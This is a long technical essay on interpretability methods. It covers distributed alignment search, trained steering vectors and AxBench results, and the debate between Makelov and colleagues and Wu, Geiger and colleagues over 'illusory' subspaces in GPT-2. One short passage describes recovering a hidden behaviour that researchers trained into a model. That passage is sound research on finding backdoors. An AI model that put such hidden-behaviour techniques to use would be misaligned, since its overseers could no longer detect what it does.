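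The organisers describe changes to the featuriser but none to the objective, so both entries presumably still train on the outcome of the interchange, as DAS does. If so, their success is evidence about how to search more efficiently for a large effect. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently expressive featuriser can find almost any variable, even one absent from the model, and they call for more controls. The warning may apply less to these two entries than to non-linear methods in general, because the organisers say the small network operates only during training. The final test may therefore swap ordinary linear features, although the extra layers could still have influenced which features the search found.

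### What a ranking by success measures

In CausalGym, DAS minimises a cross-entropy loss that falls as the source answer becomes more probable. The benchmark ranks methods by a score that rises for almost the same reason, so DAS trains on nearly the same quantity that determines its rank. Testing on new pairs shows that the direction DAS learns generalises to other sentences from the template, but not that the score measures how well a method has located a variable.

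The ranking is a fair guide to which method to use for changing the model's output, but as evidence about the network, a score means different things for different methods. A probe is trained without any information about the effect of patching, so if patching along its direction changes the answer, the result confirms a prediction. DAS optimises its direction to produce that effect. In this respect, the probe's score of 3.66 can be better evidence for its direction than DAS's score of 10.74 is for the direction it found.

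But a low score for the probe is ambiguous. The probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies the feature, while DAS found what the network uses. Control tasks cannot settle this for a particular layer and position. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that control tasks test whether the same search also succeeds with arbitrary answers, and a random network tests whether it succeeds without training. Neither measures how much of the effect at that layer and position the trained network produces by itself.

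MIB avoids part of the problem because it trains both DAS and the methods that select fixed features on the outcome of the intervention. Its comparison of neurons with autoencoder entries is easier to interpret because the training is similar for both. DAS still has more freedom than either, since it learns the directions as well as how to combine them.

IIA also cannot exceed 100%, which prevents it from rewarding ever larger effects but can hide them. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at the last state before the output. In 1,103 combinations of model and task, DAS moved the log odds further than replacing the whole input did. In 317 of these, both methods reached 100% accuracy, so they would have scored equally on a benchmark based on accuracy.

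MIB's circuit track shows how much the choice of score can matter. One score keeps rising as the circuit prefers the right answer more strongly, even when its preference exceeds the full model's. The other measures the distance from the full model's preference, so a circuit that exceeds it does worse. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, a method that chose connections by integer programming beat a simpler baseline on the first score, by 1.22 to 1.00, but did worse on the second, where lower is better, with 0.45 to the baseline's 0.09. In the causal-variable track, only the indirect object identification task uses a score of the second kind, a squared distance between the network's logits and those of the high-level causal model. The team that beat DAS on cities did not enter that task.

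## Directions trained to steer a model

DAS copies a value from one run into another to find where a network stores a variable. Researchers also use gradient descent to make a model write in a particular style or about a particular topic. They call this steering, and usually do it by adding a steering vector to the state at one layer while the model generates text.

As with DAS, if a trained direction steers the model successfully, the model itself may use that direction, or training may only have found a change to the activations that later layers happen to turn into the wanted text. The difference may not matter to an engineer, but only the first case would show how the network normally computes.

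### Adding a vector and copying a value

Let v be a direction. Steering with strength α gives

new state = state + αv,

whereas an interchange adds (v · Δ)v, where Δ is again the source state minus the base state. Both move the state along v, but an interchange can move it only as far as the two inputs differ. In the earlier example with base (1, 2), source (6, 2) and direction (0.6, 0.8), that distance is 3. A steering vector along the same direction can move the state by 3 or by 300. It also pushes every input equally, while an interchange does nothing when the two runs already agree along v.

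Steering adds a vector whose size doesn't depend on the inputs, so training can find a different direction than it would for interchanges. For small changes, an interchange along v changes the log odds by (w · v) × (v · Δ), where w is the gradient of the log odds and Δ is the difference between the two inputs. Adding α units of v changes the log odds by α(w · v), which doesn't depend on Δ and is largest when v points along w. In the example of a random network, Δ = (4, 0) and w = (0, 3), so the best steering direction is (0, 1). The two inputs don't differ along this direction, so an interchange has no effect, but adding 4 units raises the log odds by 12.

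### Maximising the likelihood of a text

The most common objective is to make a desired text as probable as possible. An early example, *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), chooses the vector v that maximises

Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, v)

over the tokens xₜ of one sentence, with the model frozen.

 

One method trains a separate vector for each target sentence. In GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, each vector has at most 768 numbers. According to *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), these vectors made the model reproduce their target sentences almost perfectly. Even so, GPT-2 itself probably doesn't have a separate direction for each of those sentences.

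*ReFT* (2024), short for representation finetuning, grew directly out of DAS. Its main version, LoReFT, keeps the learned subspace P but needs no source input:

new state = state + P(W × state + b − Pᵀ × state).

LoReFT computes the new coordinates from the current state as W × state + b, where the matrix W and the vector b are learned. An interchange would instead compute them from another run, as Pᵀ × source state. In the two-dimensional example, the interchange raises the base's value along (0.6, 0.8) from 2.2 to the source's 5.2. With W = 0 and b = 20, LoReFT would set that value to 20 for every input.

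LoReFT's training minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt and y the desired answer. This objective is effect-seeking, like the cross-entropy loss in DAS. LoReFT edits only a few token positions, at the start and end of the prompt. It beat every other method in the comparison on eight commonsense reasoning tasks, and needed 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, a standard method that adds a product of two thin matrices to a model's weights.

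Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024) argue in *What is representation finetuning?* that better causal abstraction brings more control, and they hope that ReFT will also help researchers study how models work. The reverse inference, from control to understanding, is weaker. A variant called DiReFT drops the two features that made LoReFT resemble an interchange, which are the requirement that the columns of P be perpendicular and the subtraction of the old coordinates, yet it performed only slightly worse on the commonsense tasks.

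### AxBench and the size of the vector

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether a method can bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or terms related to apple trees, into a model's answers to unrelated instructions. Each concept comes with 72 training instructions and answers that mention it. A language model grades new answers from 0 to 2, separately for whether they include the concept, follow the instruction and read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that mentions the bridge fluently but ignores the instruction scores 0. Unlike the log odds score in CausalGym, this score stops rising when the steering becomes too strong.

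The table combines results from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026). The Gemma scores are averages across 500 concepts, and the Qwen scores are averages across 100 concepts.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.70 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
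| Difference of means | 0.30 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder entry | 0.18 | 0.19 | not tested |
| Likelihood, strength fixed at 1 in training | 0.07 | 0.02 | not tested |
| Likelihood, strength varied in training | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Likelihood, strength learned with the direction | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Preference loss, strength varied in training | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Preference loss, learned strength, prompt tokens only | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.10 |

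The three likelihood rows have the same objective, but their scores on Gemma-2-2B range from 0.07 to 0.74 depending on how the vector's size is set. Varying the strength means drawing it at random during training. Researchers then pick the best strength for each vector on five instructions and test the vector at that strength on five others.

Bao and colleagues instead train α and v together. One training step changes αv by

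(change in α) × v + α × (change in v) + (change in α) × (change in v),

and they require each of these terms to keep its size as the model gets wider. For a state with n dimensions, this leads them to a learning rate proportional to √n for α and 1/√n for v. If the state becomes four times as wide, the first doubles and the second halves.

The preference loss, called RePS, compares two answers to the same instruction, one with the concept (c) and one without it (y). With the vector added, it computes

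D₊ = β × log p(c) / |c| − log p(y) / |y|,

where |c| and |y| are the answers' lengths in tokens. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unmodified model considers c much less likely than y. A second score, D₋, reverses the roles of the two answers, after removing any positive component along v from the state. The loss is −log σ(D₊) − log σ(D₋), so training rewards a direction that brings the concept in when added and keeps it out when removed.

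An older preference loss, BiPO, measures each answer's probability relative to the unmodified model's. It scored only 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B. Wu and colleagues suspect that this comparison limits the vector's effect, because the unmodified model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in a programming answer. Their reasoning makes sense for control, but it also means that the objective trains the vector to produce behaviour the model would almost never produce by itself.

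### Whether vectors work beyond their training prompts

AxBench tests vectors on new instructions, so its scores already measure more than memorisation of the training answers. Wu and colleagues also tested whether vectors trained by likelihood only to introduce a concept could suppress it. They gave the vectors negative strengths, used them on prompts that called for the concept, and reversed the concept grade so that leaving the concept out scored higher. On Gemma-2-2B these vectors scored 1.21, about the same as the RePS vectors, while a prompt telling the model to avoid the concept scored 1.40. A direction that can both add and suppress a concept would be better evidence of a link to that concept than one that only adds it, but without the unmodified model's score we cannot tell how much of the 1.21 is due to the vector.

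Steering also damages unrelated abilities. Bao and colleagues steered models towards a concept while the models solved school mathematics problems. The table gives the models' accuracy when steered with vectors trained by likelihood.

| Condition | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
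| Vector added at every token | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Vector added at four prompt tokens | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |

If a vector only turned on the model's own representation of a topic, we would expect it to do about as much damage as asking for the topic in words. Adding it at every token does far more damage. A correct direction applied too strongly could also cause this, but lowering the strength of these vectors to 80% or 50% did not remove the trade-off between keeping a model's abilities and resisting prompts that tell it to avoid the concept.

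Editing four prompt tokens preserves more of the model's abilities than editing every token, but it generalises less well to long prompts in small models. On the mathematics problems, whose prompts had about 1,000 tokens, the steering score on Gemma-2-2B was 0.36 with four edited tokens and 0.66 when the vector acted on every token. On Qwen2.5-32B, four edited tokens scored higher, at 1.04 compared with 0.75 for every token. Bao and colleagues also found that the best direction depends on whether the vector acts on four tokens or on all of them. Training therefore does not return a single direction for "apple trees" at a given layer.

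Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that steering is effective on average, but that its effect varies in size between inputs and is unreliable for many behaviours. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *RepBench* that most methods are also tested only on data built for one paper. They tried to match the hidden states for 16 concepts across independent benchmarks. The right concept came first 20.6% of the time with one benchmark on each side and 33.9% with three, where guessing would give about 6%. This suggests that a direction learned from one dataset partly reflects that dataset, although the test involved no steering.

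### Autoencoder entries chosen for what they respond to

The low score for sparse autoencoders is surprising because AxBench took its concepts from automatic descriptions of autoencoder entries. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the descriptions caused the low score. They relabelled the entries of autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts. For example, they labelled an entry "baseball" if it was active on most posts with that tag and mainly on those posts. They then discarded entries with little expected influence on the output and kept the 50 best matches.

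Steering with these entries came close to LoRA's published score but remained below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the steering strength separately for each entry, which AxBench had not done for autoencoders, so better labels may not account for the whole gain.

Even entries selected only by what they responded to tended to bring their labelled topic into the text. As with a probe, this effect is better evidence that the model links the direction to the topic than a higher score from a vector trained to produce that topic.

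### Searching for any large effect

The methods above need examples of the desired text. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, search without them. They add a vector v at an early layer and look for the one that most changes a later layer. In its simplest form, the objective is to maximise

Σ ‖zₜ(v) − zₜ(0)‖², subject to ‖v‖ = R,

where zₜ(v) is the later layer's state at token t after adding v. Fixing the length R is essential, since otherwise the search could keep increasing the effect by making the vector longer.

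For a very small R, the change in the later layer is approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of slopes between the two layers. The best v is the direction that J stretches most, and every successful search would find it, up to its sign. At larger R the network is no longer approximately linear, and different random starts can end at different vectors. Mack and Turner use this to collect a variety of behaviours, and sometimes force new vectors to be perpendicular to earlier ones. They found that a small R had no effect, a large R produced gibberish, and an intermediate R usually produced fluent but different text. Many vectors are still uninteresting. In one experiment, most of the 32 vectors only rephrased the model's usual answer.

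One vector, found using a single arithmetic prompt, made Qwen-1.8B work through problems step by step and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same type from 11% to 63%. The objective contained no correct answers, so the model probably already had the ability. In another test, researchers trained a hidden behaviour into the model and recovered it using a prompt that did not trigger it on its own, although the search missed subtler hidden behaviours. Because the researchers knew the behaviour existed, recovering it is better evidence than an interesting response alone.

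Mack and Turner propose that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must matter to the network's later computations. As evidence, they observe that random vectors of the same length do little. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) explains that equal length is a weak control because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions that carry features, so it disturbs the output less. That paper therefore adjusts the random vector's length until the vector changes the output distribution as much as the one being tested. Mack and Turner had the impression that random vectors did not produce meaningfully different text at any length, but they describe this as subjective.

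Even if the principle is right, it shows only that later layers respond to the direction, which could still be a dormant one.

A successor, deep causal transcoding, learns many vectors together. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) describes it as fitting a small network to predict how an edit at one layer changes a later layer, then using that network's input directions as steering vectors.

### Many vectors with the same effect

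Many different directions can steer a model towards the same behaviour. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, jacob g w started with one vector found using Mack and Turner's method, then searched for others that were perpendicular to it and to each other but had a similar effect. Because this search deliberately looked for alternatives, it does not show how often ordinary training runs would find different vectors. It does show that a vector's success is very weak evidence that it is the model's only direction for writing code, or even its main one.

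A steering vector can be any length, which may help to explain this. In the linear approximation, a vector's effect depends only on its component along the gradient w. If 800 perpendicular unit vectors all have equal components along w, each can have a cosine similarity with w of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. Each would then need to be about 28 times as long as a vector pointing straight along w to have the same effect. A steering vector can be that long if its other components do little harm. Real networks are not linear, so this shows only that one sensitive direction would be enough for hundreds of vectors to work.

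### Matching the source run

In another paper of 2026, Bao and co-authors returned to the interchange. As Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it, their method, CDAS, trains a subspace as DAS does but replaces the cross-entropy loss. Bao and co-authors argue that maximising a probability makes steering prone to overfitting. CDAS instead minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the patched run's next-token probabilities p and the source run's probabilities q:

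JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), where m = (p + q)/2

and KL(p, m) = Σ p log(p/m), summed over all possible next tokens. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. CDAS is therefore target-aimed, and its target is something the network actually produced. The distance that the state can move also comes from the source run, so there is no strength to choose.

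However, the penalty for overshooting is small. Suppose there are two possible answers and the source run has a logit difference of 4, which gives the preferred answer a probability of 98.2%. A patch that reaches only 0 has a divergence of 0.18. A patch that overshoots to 8 raises the probability to 99.97%, and its divergence is 0.006, about 32 times smaller. Unlike cross-entropy, CDAS pulls an overshooting patch back towards the source run's logit difference, but only weakly once the model is confident.

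Matching the whole distribution also makes the choice of input pairs important. If the source review differs from the base in both sentiment and topic, and both affect the next word, the loss is lowest for a subspace that captures both. CDAS can therefore isolate sentiment only if the pairs keep the topic fixed or vary it so that capturing topic in the subspace does not lower the loss.

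## A direction in GPT-2 that works through an unused pathway

A patch can reproduce the source run's output exactly, as CDAS tries to do, but work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used DAS to find such a direction in GPT-2 small. Patching along it changes the model's answer through a layer that normally contributes almost nothing to the task. They call this an interpretability illusion, but several of the researchers who developed DAS replied that nothing about the direction is illusory.

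### A network with three hidden neurons

The phenomenon occurs even in a tiny network that returns its input, a number x, unchanged. Its input weights (1, 0, 1) turn x into the state (x, 0, x), and its output weights (0, 2, 1) turn that state into 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x. Only the third neuron, h₃, contributes to the output. The first, h₁, also holds x, but its output weight is zero, and the second, h₂, has an output weight of 2 but is zero on every input.

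Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so they differ by (4, 0, 4).

| What we patch | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The plane spanned by h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should, and patching h₁ or h₂ does nothing. But patching the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ also changes the output to 5. The difference between the states has a component of 4/√2 = 2.83 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state. This sets h₂ to 2, a value it doesn't take on any input. Its output weight doubles that value, which raises the output by 4 while h₃ stays at its base value of 1.

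Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected, which means that setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged. They call h₂ dormant, which means that copying its value from one normal input to another almost never changes the output much, but setting it to some other value would. Dormancy therefore depends on the set of inputs, and a direction that is dormant on one task may be active on another.

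In a linear network, the earlier formula (w · v) × (v · Δ) gives the effect exactly, where w now holds the output weights and Δ is again the difference between the states. Let d be a disconnected direction and r a dormant one perpendicular to it, and let v = d cos α + r sin α. Since w · d = 0 and r · Δ = 0, the effect is

cos α × sin α × (d · Δ) × (w · r).

The disconnected part varies between inputs, and the dormant part affects the output. The product cos α × sin α is largest at 45°, where it is ½, so a search for large effects should mix the two parts equally. In the toy network this gives ½ × 4 × 2 = 4. The earlier example of DAS in a random network had the same structure.

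A target-aimed objective would not prevent this effect, because the patched output is exactly the source's output of 5. Patching the whole plane of h₁ and h₂ does prevent it, because each neuron then takes its own value from the source and h₂ stays at zero. The effect occurs only because patching along a single slanted direction changes both neurons together.

### The name-position signal

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model using indirect object identification, a task with prompts like "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". They chose this task because *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) had already described in detail how GPT-2 small solves it. The model first detects which name is repeated. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (of 12, numbered from 0) then write a signal at the last token that mainly means "ignore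 the first name" or "ignore the second name". Name mover heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

The position signal has two values, so it could plausibly be encoded in a single direction. Swapping the first two names in the example gives a source input in which the repeated name comes first. If we copy only the position signal from that source, the model should ignore "Mary" in the base sentence and output "John".

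Makelov and colleagues ran DAS at two sites, both at the last token. One was the residual stream after layer 8, where the name movers pick up the signal, and the other was inside layer 8's multilayer perceptron (MLP). Every transformer layer has an MLP as well as attention heads. The MLP processes each token position separately. It multiplies the residual stream's 768 numbers by a matrix W_in to get a value for each of 3,072 hidden neurons, then applies the GELU function to each value. A second matrix, W_out, turns the results back into 768 numbers, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for layer 8's MLP in the task.

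DAS maximised the logit difference in favour of the name that would be correct after copying the position from one input to the other, so its objective was effect-seeking. In some training pairs, the position was the same in both inputs, so the patch should not change the answer. The training sentences used two templates, and the test sentences used a third, with new names, objects and places.

### What the learned MLP direction does

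The main score is the fractional logit difference decrease,

1 − (logit difference with the patch) / (logit difference without it),

averaged over prompts. It is 0% when nothing changes and 100% when the model no longer prefers either name. GPT-2 small's logit difference in favour of the right name averages about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1. A decrease of 46.7% from that average would leave odds of about 6 to 1. The second column gives the share of patches that made the model predict the repeated name.

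| What the patch copies | Logit difference decrease | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without the part name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

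Copying one direction in the MLP state removes nearly half of the model's preference for the right name, but copying the whole state slightly increases that preference. The explanation is easy to test in an MLP because its hidden neurons affect the rest of the network only through W_out. This matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the space, have no effect on its output. These dimensions form the null space of W_out, and all directions in it are causally disconnected.

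The null-space test splits the learned direction into a part inside the null space and a remainder perpendicular to it, then patches along only the remainder. If the network used the direction, removing a part that cannot affect anything should make little difference. Here, removing it shrank the decrease from 46.7% to 13.5%. The null-space part and the remainder had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the 45° calculation predicts. The states for the two name orders also differed much more along the null-space part than along the remainder. The patch caused the MLP, which otherwise wrote little about name position to the residual stream, to write a strong signal for the opposite position.

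A single direction might be too small to capture what the MLP does, so Makelov and colleagues repeated the search with 100 dimensions. This gave a decrease of 62% in the MLP. They then split each basis vector into its disconnected part and the remainder, and patched the 200-dimensional space spanned by these parts. The decrease fell to 17%, so the larger patch had less effect, as with the plane in the toy network. In the residual stream, the same procedure only changed the result from 190% to 200%.

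### A direction that follows the known circuit

Makelov and colleagues argue that the direction DAS found in the residual stream is faithful to the model's computation, so they do not reject the method. To adapt their null-space test to the residual stream, where later layers together read every direction, they used the three main name mover heads as a proxy. The matrices these heads use to read the last token have a combined row space of 192 of the 768 dimensions. On average, a random direction would have half of its length in that space, while the learned direction has 91%. When they removed the part of the learned direction outside that space, the decrease in logit difference fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

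A second direction is derived from the mechanism rather than from patching. It is the gradient of the name movers' attention to one name over the other, averaged over many prompts, so moving the state along it shifts their attention the most. Patching along this direction gave a decrease of 111.5%. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions.

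They also checked which components write to the learned residual direction. Among the attention heads, only those that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the signal wrote different values for the two name orders, and the layer 8 MLP did not. So a component known to produce the signal writes to this direction, and components known to depend on the signal read from it.

They recommend running searches in the residual stream because it is a bottleneck. Everything that later layers receive from earlier ones at that token passes through it, so no signal can bypass the site while the patch opens a second route. A search there can still exaggerate the effect, though, and the accepted direction also moves the answer further than copying the whole state does, as Tanyel and Ayvaz point out in their geometric account of the illusion.

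### Why MLP layers invite the problem

Makelov and colleagues expect a misleading direction in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, even if the MLP plays no part in the task. Such an MLP is likely to have both necessary ingredients.

The dormant part exists because W_out has full rank. For any direction u in the residual stream, some pattern of hidden activations makes the MLP write exactly u. One such pattern is W_out⁺u, where W_out⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_out. If u is the direction that the name movers read, setting the hidden activations to this pattern will redirect the name movers, even if the MLP never produces it on its own.

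The disconnected part exists because the MLP reads the residual stream that carries the signal, and W_in has full rank, so it passes the signal on to the hidden neurons. The GELU curve distorts the signal without destroying it, and most of the space of hidden neurons lies in the null space of W_out. To test how much of the signal survives, Makelov and colleagues added or subtracted a small random vector in the residual stream and trained a classifier on the hidden neurons to tell which they had done. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time when the vector had 10% of the length of a typical state, and 87% of the time when it had 1%.

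Neither ingredient depends on what the MLP has learned. They also made a version of the layer 8 MLP with random weights, scaled so that its output had the usual size, and trained a new direction in its hidden neurons. To avoid disrupting the model, they kept the real MLP in place and added only the change that the patch caused in the random version's output. This direction reduced the logit difference even more than the one from the trained MLP. A successful patch at this site is therefore better evidence of the MLP's position in the network than of what it computes.

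### Rank-one fact editing

The same mechanism may explain a puzzle about editing facts in language models. ROME, a method from 2022, makes a model give a new answer to a question such as where the Eiffel Tower is. It changes one MLP's output matrix to

W_out + abᵀ,

where a and b are vectors. With hidden state x, the edited layer's output changes by (b · x)a, so b determines when the edit acts and a determines what it writes. Because abᵀ has only one independent row, this is called a rank-one edit. Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that such edits succeed even in layers that do not appear to store the fact.

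Patching along a direction v changes the layer's output by (v · Δ)W_out v. This has the same form as the change from a rank-one weight edit, with one vector reading the hidden state and another writing to the residual stream. For any single patch, Makelov and colleagues derive a rank-one edit that makes an identical change at the patched token. Unlike the patch, the edit applies at every token, but in practice the two had nearly the same effect on the answers.

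The toy network shows that an edit can work through a component the network had never used. Raising the output weight of h₁ from 0 to 4 makes the network return 5 instead of 1 for the input 1. This works because h₁ happens to vary with the input.

Makelov and colleagues also trained directions in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, one for each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. In many layers, patching along the direction changed the model's answer, but patching the whole MLP or only the connected part of the direction had almost no effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the paper, reports that the two subjects' activations differed mostly along the disconnected part (cosine similarity of about 0.9).

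Conversely, for layers 20 to 35, they could closely approximate ROME's edits with an intervention that sets the state's value along one direction to zero. This intervention is slightly more flexible than a patch because the vector need not have length one. Without the disconnected part, the intervention achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

Opening a dormant pathway is not a flaw in ROME, because an edit can change the model in any way. But a successful edit does not show that the layer had stored the fact.

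### The objection that accepted directions fail too

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded two months after the first version, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They call the directions "discoveries about distributed representations" and argue that the null-space test can also reject explanations that everyone accepts.

They begin by splitting a direction v into a disconnected part n and a remainder r. Because W_out ignores n, the patch changes the MLP's output by

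(n · Δ) × W_out r + (r · Δ) × W_out r.

The first term is the supposed illusion. It is present whenever the inputs differ along n, and nothing in training keeps natural variation out of the null space of later weights. Wu and colleagues therefore agree that such directions will be common in MLPs, but they regard this as just a fact about geometry.

Their example is h₃, the neuron that carries the signal in the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. It splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with all of h₃ raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching with only the remainder raises it to 1.8. The remainder keeps just 20% of the effect, so h₃ would count as an illusion under the test.

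This figure depends on the length of the remainder, which is about 0.45. The length enters the formula twice, once when we measure the difference between the states and once when we move the base state. Makelov and colleagues patch along the direction that the remainder spans, which is equivalent to scaling the remainder to length one. The patched state is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ keeps its full effect. Wu and colleagues mention the scaling in a footnote but say it would make the drop larger, which is incorrect for this network.

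Even with the correction, the test fails in the toy network. The output depends on only one combination of the three neurons, so the remainders of h₃ and (1, 1, 0)/√2 point the same way. Scaled to length one, both keep their full effect. Without scaling, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h₃. The test therefore does not distinguish the two directions, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point that it does not define faithfulness.

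The MLP in GPT-2 is different because W_out reads 768 combinations of neurons, so the remainder does not have to point in any particular direction. Scaling also cannot explain the drop there, because the decrease still fell by 71% after Makelov and colleagues scaled the remainder.

### Changing the basis

A deeper objection is that the labels "faithful" and "illusory" depend on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues had already noticed this in an appendix to the first version of their paper, where they rotate the toy network's hidden state so that the supposedly illusory direction becomes one of the axes.

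| New axis | Value on input x | Output weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71x | 1.41 | carries the signal |
| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −1.22x | 0 | disconnected |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 1.73 | dormant |

The network still returns x, since 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. But the first axis now carries the signal, and the old h₃ equals −0.82 times the second axis plus 0.58 times the third. The old h₃ is now a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction, which is the objection to (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the original coordinates.

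Wu and colleagues use a different rotation, in which the network computes x − x + x. In this basis, (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries one copy of x, a second axis carries another copy that cancels it, and h₃ carries a third. Patching the first or third copy makes the network return the source's value. They conclude that the network has more than one correct causal abstraction and that interchange interventions on these directions alone cannot show which one is real.

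Makelov and colleagues concede the point for the toy network. They call its division into disconnected, dormant and faithful directions artificial and say they use it only for exposition. They also concede that if one could freely mix activations from different components of a transformer, calling the MLP direction illusory would be "much more tenuous".

Their defence is that real components are not interchangeable coordinates. The rotation that exchanges the roles in the toy network mixes three neurons in the same layer, but an equivalent rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's hidden neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them. Heads appear to move information between tokens, while MLPs often appear to recall facts or common word pairs, so a description that mixes them would probably be more complicated. This argument is about which explanations are useful, and it assumes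 that the boundaries between components are meaningful.

The possibility of cancelling copies is harder to dismiss, because the copies can exist inside a single MLP. One could view the sum of the disconnected and dormant directions as promoting one name and their difference as promoting the other, with a total effect near zero. Researchers have found attention heads that partly cancel each other in this way. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation less likely here, because features that are individually strong but cancel almost exactly should be rare. They also argue that a similar direction should exist in every MLP between two communicating components. The explanation would therefore require all of those MLPs to take part in the task, but most known circuits use only a few.

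### Objections to the training and evaluation

Wu and colleagues also question whether a careful user of DAS would have believed any of the experiments' findings. The MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 small solves about 91% of the prompts. In their Alpaca study, successful alignments had an IIA of around 85%, so they would have read 4.2% as a failure to find the variable.

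They add that the fractional score can exaggerate trivial changes, which is true when a model hardly prefers either name. If the model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and the patch lowers it to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by half while the behaviour stays the same. But GPT-2 small starts at average odds of about 27 to 1, so a 46.7% decrease in the logit difference is a large change in its confidence.

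Wu and colleagues' criticism of the facts experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and evaluated it on that same pair. Such a direction only has to match a high-level causal model that always returns the answer for a single known source. Many directions in a large state could do that, and none of them would have to work for a third landmark. Wu and colleagues would require training on many examples and testing on others. Geiger, who signed their reply, also co-wrote the published version of the original paper, which says that the effect seems strongest when a search overfits a small dataset. The name-position experiment does not have this flaw, since its test sentences used a new template and new words.

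Wu and colleagues then searched for the name-position signal themselves, training one direction at each of seven sites in every layer with 200 pairs. The table gives the IIA at the last token in layer 8.

| Site | IIA |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | 11% |
| Output of the attention heads | 48% |
| MLP hidden neurons | 4% |
| MLP output | 0% |
| Residual stream leaving the layer | 69% |

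These results agree with Wang and colleagues' account, in which attention heads add the signal and the MLP does not. Ranking the DAS results by IIA pointed to the right places and gave little reason to suspect that the MLP contributes. The two groups' measurements also agree closely, with an IIA of about 4% in the MLP in both studies and 69% to 75% in the residual stream.

But the MLP direction's low IIA doesn't distinguish it from real contributors, which can also score low. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each attention head of layer 8 separately, every head scored 0%, including heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had found to carry the signal. Together, those two heads scored below 20%. A component that carries only part of a distributed signal can rarely flip the answer alone, which is why Makelov and colleagues preferred a score based on the logit difference. They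 note that three components with effects like the MLP direction's would reliably change the answer.

### Evidence that bears on the dispute

The two groups agree on what patches along this direction do, so more such patches would not settle their disagreement. They disagree about what else a direction needs to count as part of an explanation of the network. Wu and colleagues count a direction as part of the network's latent causal structure if it reliably supports the predicted interventions. Makelov and colleagues also require that the network's own computation on normal inputs depend on it.

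The whole-MLP patch is the clearest evidence about normal computation, because it gives every hidden neuron a value the model itself produced and does not depend on how the state is divided into directions. Its result of −8% shows that the layer passes on no net signal towards the other name. The toy network cannot provide this evidence, since copying its whole state gives the source's value regardless of which direction one prefers.

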